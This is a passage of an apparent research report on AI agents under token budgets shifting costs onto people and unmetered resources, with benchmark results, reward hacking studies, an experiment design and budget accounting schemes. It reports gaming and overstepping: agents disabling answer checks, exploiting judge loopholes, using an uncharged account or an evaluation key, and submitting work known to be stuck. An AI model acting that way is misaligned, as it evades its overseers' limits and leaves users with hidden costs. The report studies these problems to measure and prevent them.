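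$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \cdot (\text{questions}) - \beta \cdot (\text{words in the final answer})$$

Accuracy was scored from 0 to 100, and the prompt stated both prices. With training, the share of runs in which the agent asked a question fell from 55 to 43 to 18 percent as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 2 to 20. Stating the price without training reduced questions less reliably. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked in 24 percent of runs when questions were free and in 50 percent at the highest price, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 34 to 22 percent.

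This setup could test for cost shifting, because a higher penalty on words gives the assistant a reason to ask the user a question instead of listing several answers. Berant and colleagues report that the assistant listed several answers less often as the penalty rose, but they don't report whether it asked more questions.

### Models that ask too few questions

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 database and software tasks and introduced three to five gaps or contradictions into the instructions for each. An agent could resolve each one by putting a well-aimed question to a simulated expert, at no charge. No task was solvable without resolving all of them. These are the results for the database tasks, where success means that at least one of three attempts worked:

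| Model | Success with full instructions | Success when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant | Questions per task (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 4.3 |

The last column assumes that each task has 3.8 gaps on average and that each relevant question resolves one. On that estimate, the two GPT models asked far too few questions. Gemini asked more questions than there were gaps but left two fifths of the gaps unresolved, so a model can waste the expert's time and still not get what it needs. On the software tasks, no model succeeded more than 9.4 percent of the time when it had to ask.

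Across the 156 scenarios in *DelegationBench* (2026), every model stopped to ask the user less often when it was acting than when it was only judging whether an action needed approval. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from long workplace, coding and tool-use tasks, and found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models too few.

Budgets in the prompt seem to have little effect on this. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 needed an expensive research tool to answer 115 questions. It used the tool on 0.9 percent of them with a budget that covered the cost and on 2.6 percent with a much larger one. Using the tool counted against the budget, so the result doesn't show what the model would do with a free human helper.

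These results are evidence against the idea that agents generally ask too many questions because questions are unmetered. But they don't show that agents spare people's time, because a wrong guess leaves the user to find and fix the mistake. Sun and colleagues therefore class a session as high-effort if the agent gets a vague request wrong without asking anything. Trinh and colleagues found that in 45 percent of what they call alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

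Real users may also want more questions than they get. Sun and colleagues had 33 people with programming experience work on 100 software repair tasks with three agents: GPT-5, an untrained model and the team's trained agent. The trained agent asked questions in 98 percent of sessions, compared with 35 percent for the others, and participants said the number of questions was about right in 79 percent of its sessions. They often criticised the other two agents for asking too few. But some found the trained agent's questions excessive or generic, and it asked participants more high-effort questions than the other agents did.

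Training can also correct agents that ask too few questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model with 0.3 for each useful question and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, so asking raises the expected reward if a question has more than a one-in-four chance of being useful. The model resolved more gaps, and a larger share of its questions were relevant. Training on database tasks also helped on software tasks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that a trained 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5's success on underspecified software tasks while asking 3.0 questions on average, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

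### Spending tokens to save questions

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 382 customer-service tasks with simulated users. It counted each question as one unit of attention, plus up to one more each for being hard to read and for being avoidable. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session. A cap of three reduced the attention used by 36 percent and lowered the task reward from 49.4 to 46.6 points. A cap of one reduced attention by 73 percent and lowered the reward to 42.3. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced attention by only 16 percent.

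The number of questions an agent asked was a poor guide to how much they helped. On telecom tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over not asking at all, while the much newer GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. On shopping tasks, where each request left out about seven requirements, the agents learned only 31 percent of them even with unlimited questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that missed requirements were a bigger problem there than unnecessary questions.

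They also had the agent review each question before asking it, using a record of what the user had already said. This cut the number of questions by another 11 percent and made the remaining ones more useful, but it used about 15,000 extra tokens per session, which cost 15 cents at the ten-check task's price of $10 per million. With caps of one to three questions, the review avoided at most about 0.2 questions per session, so each avoided question cost at least about 70 cents, the price of roughly 80 seconds of the user's time at $30 an hour.

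The review is therefore worth doing for questions that take minutes to answer, and perhaps for quick ones if better questions matter enough. An agent on a token budget has a reason to skip it either way.

### Unchecked work

An agent that skips a check saves tokens and leaves the check to whoever receives the work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) estimates this trade-off in a simulated review of drafts for a client. When the prompt gave the reviewers the true error rate, 30 percent, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the prompt put the rate at 3 percent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. Using the times given in the prompt, the lighter checking saved 21 minutes per draft, but the errors added an average of 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes later.

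Surveys suggest that something similar happens at work. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 of about 990 respondents (18.9 percent) said that AI had shifted work to the recipient more than it had eliminated work. Recipients had to verify claims, cut down long documents or redo the work. One respondent complained about colleagues who send AI-generated text with a note asking the reader to check it, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME".

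Time savings and extra checking can also occur together. In *The Illusion of Relief* (2026), a survey of 44 software practitioners, 54.5 percent said that generative AI saved them at least four hours a week, while 36.4 percent said that repeated attempts required more review and control. Both surveys rely on respondents' impressions, and neither measured how long the extra work took.

Code review leaves better records. A developer proposes a change to a project by submitting a *pull request*, and a reviewer decides whether to accept it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than human-written code. More rounds probably take more time, but a round can last a minute or an hour. The paper also cites a study in which many AI-generated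 pull requests received no review, so the extra rounds may overstate the average burden of each one.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. Respondents said the effort of reviewing AI-written code depended on whether the submitter had explained the change, tested it and kept it to a manageable size, and whether they would take responsibility for it afterwards. They didn't reject AI-written code as such. Explanations and tests use tokens, so they are natural places for an agent to save tokens. The survey didn't cover the agents' budgets.

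### More output than people can review

Even good work can overwhelm its reviewers. Suppose a reviewer can handle 10 changes a week and a team starts submitting 20. After four weeks, 40 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait four weeks if the reviewer takes them in order. Each review still takes the same amount of time, so the average review time wouldn't show the backlog.

Open-source projects are especially exposed because anyone can submit a change, and the *maintainers* who review it are often volunteers. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) says that the effort of preparing a contribution used to filter out people who weren't engaged with a project, but AI can now generate a pull request in seconds. GitHub benefits both from hosting many of these projects and from selling an AI coding assistant.

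Several projects restricted submissions in January 2026:

- **curl**, a tool for transferring data, ended its programme of payments for reported security flaws, according to *AI Slopageddon and the Open-Source Contribution Crisis* (2026).
- **Ghostty**, a terminal program, had required contributors to disclose AI use since August 2025. RedMonk, an analyst firm, reports that it then limited AI-generated contributions to maintainers and to issues they had already accepted.
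- **tldraw**, a drawing tool, began closing all outside pull requests automatically.
- **Codex**, OpenAI's own coding agent, stopped taking unsolicited pull requests. codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* reports that OpenAI gave the human cost of review as a reason.

Most projects haven't gone as far as these. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, of which 118 had a policy on AI. Of those policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74 percent required human involvement. They also cite an analysis of 294 repositories in which the acceptance rate for one-time contributors was 18 percent below an estimate of what it would otherwise have been. Some of the burden may therefore fall on newcomers whose work was worth accepting.

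A project can also close to outside code without being overwhelmed. tldraw's *Stay away from my trash* explains that the project's own team writes code with AI and asks why it would want outsiders to do the part that has become easy. Five months later, tldraw's creator also mentioned code security, according to Latent Space's *PR not welcome*. These reasons would apply even if reviewing outside code took no longer than before.

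Academic publishing now has the same imbalance. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) reports that peer reviewers spent time checking references in suspicious submissions instead of evaluating real contributions.

### Is a budget the cause?

None of these studies of review varied or recorded the agents' budgets. The studies show a burden on reviewers and colleagues, but they don't show that budgets cause it, and other causes are plausible.

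The agents may be unable to do better. A model that doesn't detect a missing requirement can't ask about it or warn the reviewer, however many tokens it has. This explanation fits the results of Trinh and colleagues for the GPT models, which rarely detected the gaps. It fits the results for Claude less well, since Claude often recognised that it was stuck.

Training for task success may also lead agents to shift work onto people, even without any pressure to save tokens. If an automated test decides the reward, an agent gets nothing for explaining its work clearly to the reviewer, and it gets as much for a lucky guess as for a confirmed answer. Sun and colleagues found that models trained only on task success gradually became worse at saving users effort and following their preferences. The cause is an incomplete objective, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but a larger token budget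 wouldn't fix it.

People's own choices matter too. The survey respondents mostly blamed colleagues who had forwarded AI output without reading it, and it is often a person who decides to submit a change to an open-source project. The sender saves time by leaving work to the recipient, much as an agent might save tokens. Some of the strain also predates generative AI. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research on delayed decisions and burnout among maintainers as the number of open pull requests grew.

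A token budget could reduce the burden on reviewers by limiting how much an agent produces, but it could also increase the burden if the agent saves tokens by skipping tests and explanations. Suppose an agent has a million tokens a day and uses 100,000 on each change, including 40,000 for tests and an explanation. It can submit ten changes a day, and halving the budget would cut that to five. But if the agent drops the tests and explanations, it can submit 16 changes a day on the original budget, each of them harder to review.

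### Why attention is hard to meter

A token budget works because every token passes through the same provider, which counts it immediately. Human attention has no such counter. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. Each agent can look for a missing fact itself or ask. The total cost to keep down is:

$$\sum_i \big( w_i C_i + c_i N_i^S + \kappa_i N_i^Q \big) + \eta N^H$$

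For task $i$, $C_i$ is the time until it is complete, $N_i^S$ is the number of searches and $N_i^Q$ is the number of questions. $N^H$ is the total number of answers the person gives. The costs are $w_i$ per period of delay, $c_i$ per search, $\kappa_i$ per interruption and $\eta$ per answer. A token budget covers little besides the searches.

A fixed charge per question would still be inaccurate, because one agent's question can delay the others. If a user spends ten minutes on it while four other agents are waiting, each of them loses ten minutes. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking of the questions based on each task separately is optimal, so a meter that tracks only one agent can't be used to set an accurate charge for its question.

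The number of questions an agent asks is also a weak measure of how tiring a conversation is. Zhang and colleagues asked two annotators to compare conversations with different numbers of questions. The annotators found the one with more questions more tiring overall in only 62.5 percent of their judgments, where chance would give 50 percent. An agent can also put several requests into one message, which counts as a single question under the cap Zhang and colleagues used. Their reviewing agent saved attention mostly by asking less often rather than by bundling requests, but no model was trained under the cap, so the agent had no chance to learn to bundle.

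The burden of poor work is harder still to trace, because it often appears after the run has ended and falls on someone who never dealt with the agent. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that average time savings can overstate an organisation's gains when errors cause rework later, and that researchers should report the full range of times, including the rework. To do this, a company would have to link rework to the agent run that caused it, even when the two are months apart.

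Few companies keep such records. The company in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* could measure its engineers' token spending directly, but it had to use an anonymous survey to find out how much time its employees lost to colleagues' AI-generated material. Employees could report only material they suspected was AI-generated, and they had to estimate the time themselves.

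## Is the shift learned in training, and how could one test it?

Training has clearly made one kind of shifting more common, the hidden reasoning in maths models. For agents with budgets, published experiments don't yet separate shifting learned in training from shifting that comes from the model's own reasoning or its prompt. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because rewriting a prompt can remove a suggestion but may leave a trained habit in place.

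### Three explanations

Suppose an agent on a token budget starts asking its user for facts it could look up. It may have learned to do this through *reinforcement*, because runs with questions scored higher during training. It may have had no such training and arrived at the behavior by *improvisation*, after noticing during the task that questions use few tokens. Or the cause may be *prompting*, if the instructions suggested asking. These explanations predict different behavior when conditions change.

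| | New budget size | New unmetered resource | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | The shift may continue even when the budget is too loose to matter | The agent mostly keeps to resources that paid off in training | The shift survives without the advice |
| Improvisation | The shift grows as the budget tightens | The agent moves to whatever is cheapest for it | The shift stops if the agent can't find out what the budget counts |
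| Prompting | The size of the budget matters little | The agent uses only what the prompt mentions | The shift stops without the advice |

These are tendencies, and training can make a learned habit hard to tell from improvisation. A model trained on many budget sizes can learn to shift more when the stated number is small, which looks like improvisation. Training can also reinforce improvisation itself, if runs in which the model looked for unmetered resources scored higher. A designer can stop a habit of asking questions by counting questions against the budget, but an agent that has learned to look for anything unmetered will move on to another unmetered resource.

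A behaviour reinforced in training can take a single form and still appear in new tasks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another, and let them edit both. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen a few examples of cheating before reinforcement learning went on to cheat in 96 percent of its attempts, almost always by disabling the check. A 3-billion-parameter model without such examples cheated in about 60 percent, always by changing the target number to one it could reach. The cheating also carried over to other coding benchmarks.

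### Applying them to the cases

The behavior of the agents that Lamb and colleagues trained under step budgets fits reinforcement best, because the model trained only for task success rarely combined calls despite receiving the same advice. The stronger budget-trained agents also stayed ahead on ASTRA, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks that wasn't part of their training. With a budget of 32 steps, above the training maximum of 29, they combined fewer calls than with a budget of 10. A fixed habit wouldn't produce that difference, although the averages exclude runs that went over budget.

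But the untrained model already combined some calls, so the prompt or the model's own planning must also have contributed. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test prompts without the advice, so their results show the combined effect of the prompt and the training.

Meng and colleagues used existing models in RSIGym and report no training under the research budget. Claude Opus 5 found the uncharged account shortly after starting, and they mention no instruction to look for it. This suggests that the model improvised, but reinforcement in earlier, unrelated training could have taught it to search its surroundings for anything useful.

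The hidden GPU streams in CUDA-L1 appeared during training, so the model could plausibly have learned them through reinforcement, but it could also have copied them from its prompts. Existing models produced the same exploit without further training, so the behaviour can evidently have more than one cause.

### Do agents respond to a budget without training?

An agent can improvise a shift only if it takes the budget into account. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested this without extra training, using agents that could search the web and open pages. After every tool result, their Budget Tracker added a note of the calls used and remaining. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 12.6 to 14.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 9.7 to 10.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 12.2 to 14.0 percent for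 Claude Sonnet 4.

They also varied the limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Limit per tool | Tracker | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| 10 calls | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |
| 30 calls | No | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 calls | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |

Liu, Wang and colleagues emphasise that the agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 calls was as accurate as the agent without the tracker and a limit of 100, while making 40.4 percent fewer searches and costing 31.3 percent less. But when both agents had a limit of 10, the one with the tracker made more calls and cost 31 percent more. So the model responded to the count by using more of its allowance. Prompting may explain part of this, because the tracker starts with advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels.

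The limit covered only tool calls, so tokens were unmetered. The cost per question, which includes both tool calls and tokens, averages 0.61 cents per call without the tracker and 0.71 cents with it. The increase could reflect extra thinking, but the agent also opened nearly twice as many pages, and pages take many tokens to read.

More recent models still respond unevenly to budgets. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems at once with a shared budget, set at 20 or 80 percent of what each model used without a limit. In 71 of 72 comparisons, the models solved fewer problems than the best division of the same budget would have allowed, judging by their own results on single problems. *R³-Bench* also measured how often models changed strategy sensibly, given new evidence and the remaining budget. Of six leading models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 50 percent.

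*BAGEN* tests whether models can predict how much they will need to spend. Lin and colleagues let five models work without a limit, then replayed each run and asked the same model at every turn how much more it would spend. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Models that solved more tasks weren't much better at these predictions (correlation about 0.35). Across all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated their remaining spending more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

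Their estimates were still useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model called the task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered overall success by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. After training on one game, a 7-billion-parameter model's ranges contained the true figure 47 percent of the time, up from 10.5 percent. But when Lin and colleagues moved trained models to a different task, the models kept only 17 to 36 percent of the reward they had earned on the original one.

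This suggests that if an agent shifts costs because it predicts it will run out, it will usually do so late in the run. The coding agent in PostTrainBench fits this pattern, since it misused its evaluation key about seven hours into a ten-hour limit. But an agent can tell that one resource is charged and another is free without predicting that it will run out, and Opus 5 started checking its balance almost immediately.

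### How common must a behaviour be before training?

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often a model must already show a behaviour for reinforcement learning to spread it, though for a different kind of exploit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with another language model as the judge of its answers. Such judges can mistakenly accept a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each such pattern, they multiplied how often the model produced it before training ($p$) by how often the judge accepted it ($f$). With 256 responses per training step, the expected number of rewarded responses is:

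$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times p \times f$$

Exploitation took hold in 12 of the study's 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. One could have predicted that pattern from the judge's error rate alone in six of these runs, and from how often the model produced each pattern alone in two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. Those that did had first collected 234 to 804 rewarded responses.

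Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 responses contained one of these patterns, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepted them all. The researchers therefore added the patterns to the examples the model imitated before reinforcement learning. In the core experiments, none of 112 combinations of run and pattern led to exploitation when the pattern made up 0.3 percent of the examples, 2 of 112 did at 1.2 percent, and 7 of 112 did at 4.0 percent. This trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

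The study concerns judges' mistakes, but the same calculation works for a budget if $f$ is the chance that a run uses the unmetered resource and earns the reward. If 2 percent of runs include a question to the user and 60 percent of those succeed within budget, the exposure is about 3.1. If only one run in a thousand includes a question, the exposure is at most 0.26, far below the lowest level at which exploitation took hold in the main runs. If that rate stayed fixed, collecting 234 to 804 rewarded runs would take about 900 to 3,100 training steps, while Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained for only 300. A rare kind of cost shifting might therefore not appear in a short experiment but spread in a longer one. These thresholds come from one small model and may differ for larger agents.

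All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, where honest solutions rarely earned rewards, so each accepted exploit was reinforced much more strongly. Baronio and colleagues saw the same effect with copied GPU programs, and a tight budget could also produce it.

How often a behaviour appears doesn't fully predict whether it will come to dominate training, though. *SimHack* (2026) describes a coding environment in which many responses passed the example tests with a faulty program, while far fewer stored the expected answers. The rarer behaviour later dominated, possibly because a faulty program is often a failed attempt, whereas storing the answers is a method the model can repeat.

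A developer can also raise the starting frequency by accident. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model and kept the 15,600 or so that passed the tests. About 1.2 percent of these involved cheating. Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. Some of the others also learned to cheat when they were trained to imitate the kept solutions before reinforcement learning, and two of them reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent during training. A developer who kept only example runs that stayed within a token budget could make a similar mistake, because this filter would favour runs that saved tokens by using more of another resource.

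### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could train eight copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps. The copies would differ in whether the reward includes the budget, whether the unmetered resource is available, and whether the prompt contains advice about that resource. Every copy would see the same stated budgets, so that the reward is the only difference between copies trained for success alone and copies trained for success within budget. The researcher would then test each copy with and without the resource, the budget and the advice.

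| Comparison | What a difference in unmetered use would show |
|---|---|
| One copy trained for success alone, with and without a stated budget | The model's improvised response to the budget |
| Copies trained with and without the budget reward, both with a stated budget | The effect of training under the budget |
| Copies trained and tested with the advice, and copies trained and tested without it | The effect of the prompt |
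| Budget-trained copies that could and couldn't use the resource in training, both tested with it available | Whether the agent had to practise this particular shift |

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied reward hacking in models from late 2024 because they predate the standard use of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. With newer models, it would have been hard to distinguish the effects of the experiment from those of earlier training. Older models are weaker agents, however, so a researcher studying cost shifting may have to use a newer one and measure its behaviour carefully before training begins.

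That measurement should include how often the model uses the unmetered resource. If the model very rarely uses it, finding no shift is weak evidence that training doesn't produce one. The researcher could add examples of the shift, but the experiment would then test whether training spreads the behaviour, not whether the model discovers it during training.

The main measure would be the unmetered cost added per unit of metered cost saved. Let $C_0$ and $U_0$ be the average metered and unmetered costs per task in the comparison condition, and $C_1$ and $U_1$ the averages in the condition under study. The *shifting ratio* is:

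$$S = \frac{U_1 - U_0}{C_0 - C_1}$$

If metered use falls and both costs are in dollars, a ratio below zero means that unmetered use fell too. A ratio between zero and one means that some of the cost moved but the full cost still fell, and a ratio above one means that the full cost rose. In the ten-check task, each question added 50 cents of the user's time and saved 2 cents of tokens, so the ratio was 25. The researcher should also report the two differences, because the ratio can be very large when the saving is tiny.

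In this invented example, the user's time is worth $30 an hour. The first two rows come from a copy trained only for task success, and the last row comes from a copy trained with the budget reward.

| Condition | Human minutes per task | Cost of that time | Token cost | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 1.0 | $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Budget stated | 1.5 | $0.75 | $1.80 | $2.55 |
| Budget stated and trained | 4.0 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |

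Stating the budget adds half a minute per task and training adds another 2.5 minutes, so training accounts for most of the increase. The ratio for training is $1.25 / $0.80, or about 1.6. The full cost of the task rose by 20 percent, although counting only tokens would suggest that the budget had halved it.

Suppose the researcher repeats the last two rows without any advice about asking the user, and the figures are 1.4 and 1.7 minutes. Training would then add only 0.3 minutes, so most of the 2.5 minutes would have required both training and the advice.

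Another test is to remove the unmetered resource. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) detects cheating this way, counting a response as a hack if it earns the reward with a loophole present but fails once the loophole is gone. In the budget example, the researcher would stop the trained agent from asking the user questions. If its token cost rose from $1.00 to $1.70 while its success rate stayed the same, 70 cents of its savings had depended on the user.

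A small experiment of this kind needn't take much compute. Lyu, Zhao and Qin used about 242 GPU hours for their whole study, although experiments on agents that take many steps per task would need more.

### What could distort the result

A tight budget makes a task harder, and models exploit loopholes more on hard tasks even when they have no budget to save. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) placed a hidden solution and a programming error in simulated games and automatically recorded each time a model exploited either. For most models and games, exploitation rose steadily with difficulty. Forbidding exploitation reduced it but did not eliminate it. An agent with few tokens might likewise ask more questions because it is stuck rather than because questions are unmetered. A researcher could separate the two causes by running a version with the same token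 limit that charges the agent in full for each question. Only the questions that disappear in that version were due to the missing charge.

Roth and colleagues also found that once a model had exploited a game, it almost always did so again in later games of the same session. A trick improvised during a session can therefore look like a habit learned in training, so each test task should begin in a fresh session.

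Counting only the runs that finish within budget, as Lamb and colleagues did for calls per step, can also mislead. Suppose an agent asks the user for four minutes of help in half of its runs and finishes those within budget, but asks for no help in the other half and goes over. The average is two minutes per run, but a researcher who counts only the runs within budget will report four. If training then increases the share of runs of the first kind, the reported figure won't change even though the total burden on users has grown. The researcher should count every run and include the time someone spends repairing failed work.

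Chance differences between training runs are another problem. In the judge experiments, the same judge could lead to different exploits in different runs, partly because the starting examples varied. Exposure predicted only which exploit came first. In some runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. An agent might similarly first learn to combine calls and later learn to rely on its user, so a researcher should repeat the training several times and continue each run after the first shift appears.

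The hardest problem is a resource that nobody thought to record, because any use of it makes the measured ratio too low. RSIGym's services kept an itemised record of their costs, but it did not cover the second account, and Meng and colleagues learned of that account's use only through their monitoring agent. Bills from outside providers can reveal some such uses. A researcher can also close every known alternative and see whether the metered savings remain. If they do and the success rate hasn't changed, the agent has either become more efficient or found a resource the researcher doesn't know about.

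## How can a budget be designed so that costs do not escape it?

A budget can cover most computational costs if designers count everything done for a run, including the work of sub-agents. People's time is harder to cover because someone has to estimate what it is worth, and general penalties for side effects would probably miss it. Apart from repairs to timers and limits on answer length, researchers have hardly tested these remedies against cost shifting itself, so the case for them rests mostly on theory and on work on related problems.

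### Charging the run that caused the work

Web servers had a similar problem in the 1990s. An operating system shares processor time among *processes* (running programs) and records how much each one uses. But one server process could handle requests from hundreds of visitors at once, and it often passed them to other processes, so the operating system had no record of how much work each request caused.

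*Resource containers* (Banga, Druschel and Mogul, 1999) proposes charging work to the activity it serves instead of the process that does it. A *resource container* is an account for one activity, such as answering one visitor's request. A program attaches itself to a request's container while working on that request, and passes the container on if it hands the request to another program. A container can have children, whose combined use must stay within the parent's limit.

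They tested this on a server that sent out stored pages while other processes computed pages on demand, using about 2 seconds of processor time per page. With four computed pages in progress, the server's output of stored pages fell to 44 percent of its maximum. When a parent container limited the computed pages to a combined 30 percent of processor time, the output of stored pages stayed almost constant. Creating a container for every request didn't noticeably slow the server, but the researchers had to add or change more than 7,000 lines of operating system code.

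Microsoft's TokenOps does much the same for agents. Every model call carries the identifier of its run, even if a sub-agent on another machine makes it, and a shared ledger adds up the run's cost. A small program around the model checks the total before each call. As the run approaches its budget, the program can switch to a cheaper model or shorten the prompt, and at the limit it blocks further calls.

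In an early version, a research agent and a summarizing agent each counted only their own spending against a $2 budget, so the run could spend $4 without either count passing the limit. The shared ledger fixed this. In 27 trials, TokenOps lowered the average cost of a run from 6.8 to 1.4 cents and raised the share of runs that finished within the cap from 67 to 96 percent. Microsoft doesn't report the quality of the answers, so some of the saving may have come from the agents doing less work. A strict check adds a network delay to every call. By default, TokenOps checks a local copy of the total and corrects it afterwards, so agents working in parallel could briefly overspend.

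Another approach is to divide the budget in advance. If agent $A$ has a budget $B_A$, uses $c_A$ itself and gives each sub-agent $A'$ a budget $B_{A'}$, the rule is:

$$c_A + \sum_{A'} B_{A'} \le B_A$$

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that if every agent follows this rule, together they stay within the first agent's budget, no matter how often they retry. The software can check the allocation before any model runs.

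Small errors can still break such a system. *Concordat* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its software for coordinating agents accepted negative allowances. An agent with 100 tokens could have given a sub-agent −50 and kept 150.

Lost messages cause a less obvious failure. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) illustrates it with a budget of two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but gets no reply, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and takes back its allowance. B uses that allowance for a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three. Zhu and Wang's system prevents this overspending by keeping A's payment charged to the budget until a trusted record shows whether it went through. However, this can tie up part of the budget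 for payments that never went through.

All these systems cover only the work that passes through their meters. A program that wraps the model calls wouldn't have recorded the requests that Claude Opus 5 sent through a second account in RSIGym. If each run had its own access keys, the provider's bill would show such requests.

The systems also don't cover resources that nobody has listed. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) names tokens, API calls, rounds, web searches, computing time and external costs as common resources to limit, but not human attention. Microsoft's cost formula counts only tokens. One TokenOps rule saves tokens by storing an oversized tool result and giving the model a reference to it, which uses storage that the formula leaves out. This is probably harmless, but it means the software enforcing a budget can also move costs outside it.

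### Prices and caps for omitted resources

Counting a resource that the budget had left out has worked in training. Agents could no longer raise their score by using hidden GPU streams once the timer waited for every stream, and a separate answer limit for each maths problem kept hidden reasoning rare. To count people's time as well, a designer has to choose between a penalty for each unit used and a cap, usually with only a rough idea of what the time is worth.

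In the ten-check task, a price on the user's minutes could be twenty times too low and still work, because the agent could do each check itself for two cents. The price has to be more accurate when only the user knows the answer. Suppose an agent has ten questions about a vague request, and each takes the user one minute to answer, with a minute worth 50 cents. The most important answer improves the result by $2.00, the next by $1.80, and so on down to 20 cents. The reward counts these improvements.

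| Price per minute | Questions asked | Value of the answers | Cost of the user's time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 10 | $11.00 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| $0.50 | 8 | $10.40 | $4.00 | $6.40 |
| $1.50 | 3 | $5.40 | $1.50 | $3.90 |
| $5.00 | 0 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |

Setting the price ten times too low loses only 40 cents, while setting it ten times too high stops the agent from asking any questions and loses the whole $6.40. But the low price does little harm only because the agent soon runs out of questions. If it had another 100 questions worth 6 cents each, it would ask them too and waste another $44 of the user's time.

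A cap of eight questions would have the same effect here as the correct price. If the user is busy and a minute of their time really costs $1.50, the agent asks eight questions under either rule, and the user's time costs $1.60 more than the answers are worth. In this example, uncertainty about the value of the user's time is therefore no reason to prefer a price to a cap.

The choice between a price and a cap matters when the designer doesn't know how useful the questions will be. Suppose the request is clearer, so that every answer is worth $1.40 less. At 50 cents a minute, the agent asks one question, for a net gain of 10 cents. Under the cap, it asks all three questions whose answers still have value, using $1.50 of the user's time for answers worth $1.20 in total.

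A price lets an agent use more of a resource when the task needs it, and a cap limits the damage if the price is far too low. A sensible design would therefore use both, with the price near the best estimate of the resource's cost and the cap well above normal use. Fixed limits can also rule out things that are worth doing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that can't make an omelette because it must never do anything irreversible, including breaking eggs.

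### Reducing the pressure on the metered resource

If nobody can measure the omitted resource, the designer can weaken the incentive to save the metered one. Holmstrom and Milgrom, for example, recommend paying builders a fixed wage. Weakening the incentive leaves some waste that a budget would have removed.

Suppose the agent in the ten-check task uses 3,000 tokens per check and wastes 1,000 of them. Without a budget, the task costs $0.30. Under a cap of 20,000 tokens, the agent could cut the waste, which lowers the full cost to $0.20. It could also do six checks at 3,000 tokens each and ask the user about the other four figures, which raises the full cost to $2.18. Either way, all ten figures get checked within the cap, so the agent earns the same reward. The cap lowers the expected full cost only if the agent has less than about a 5 percent chance of learning to ask.

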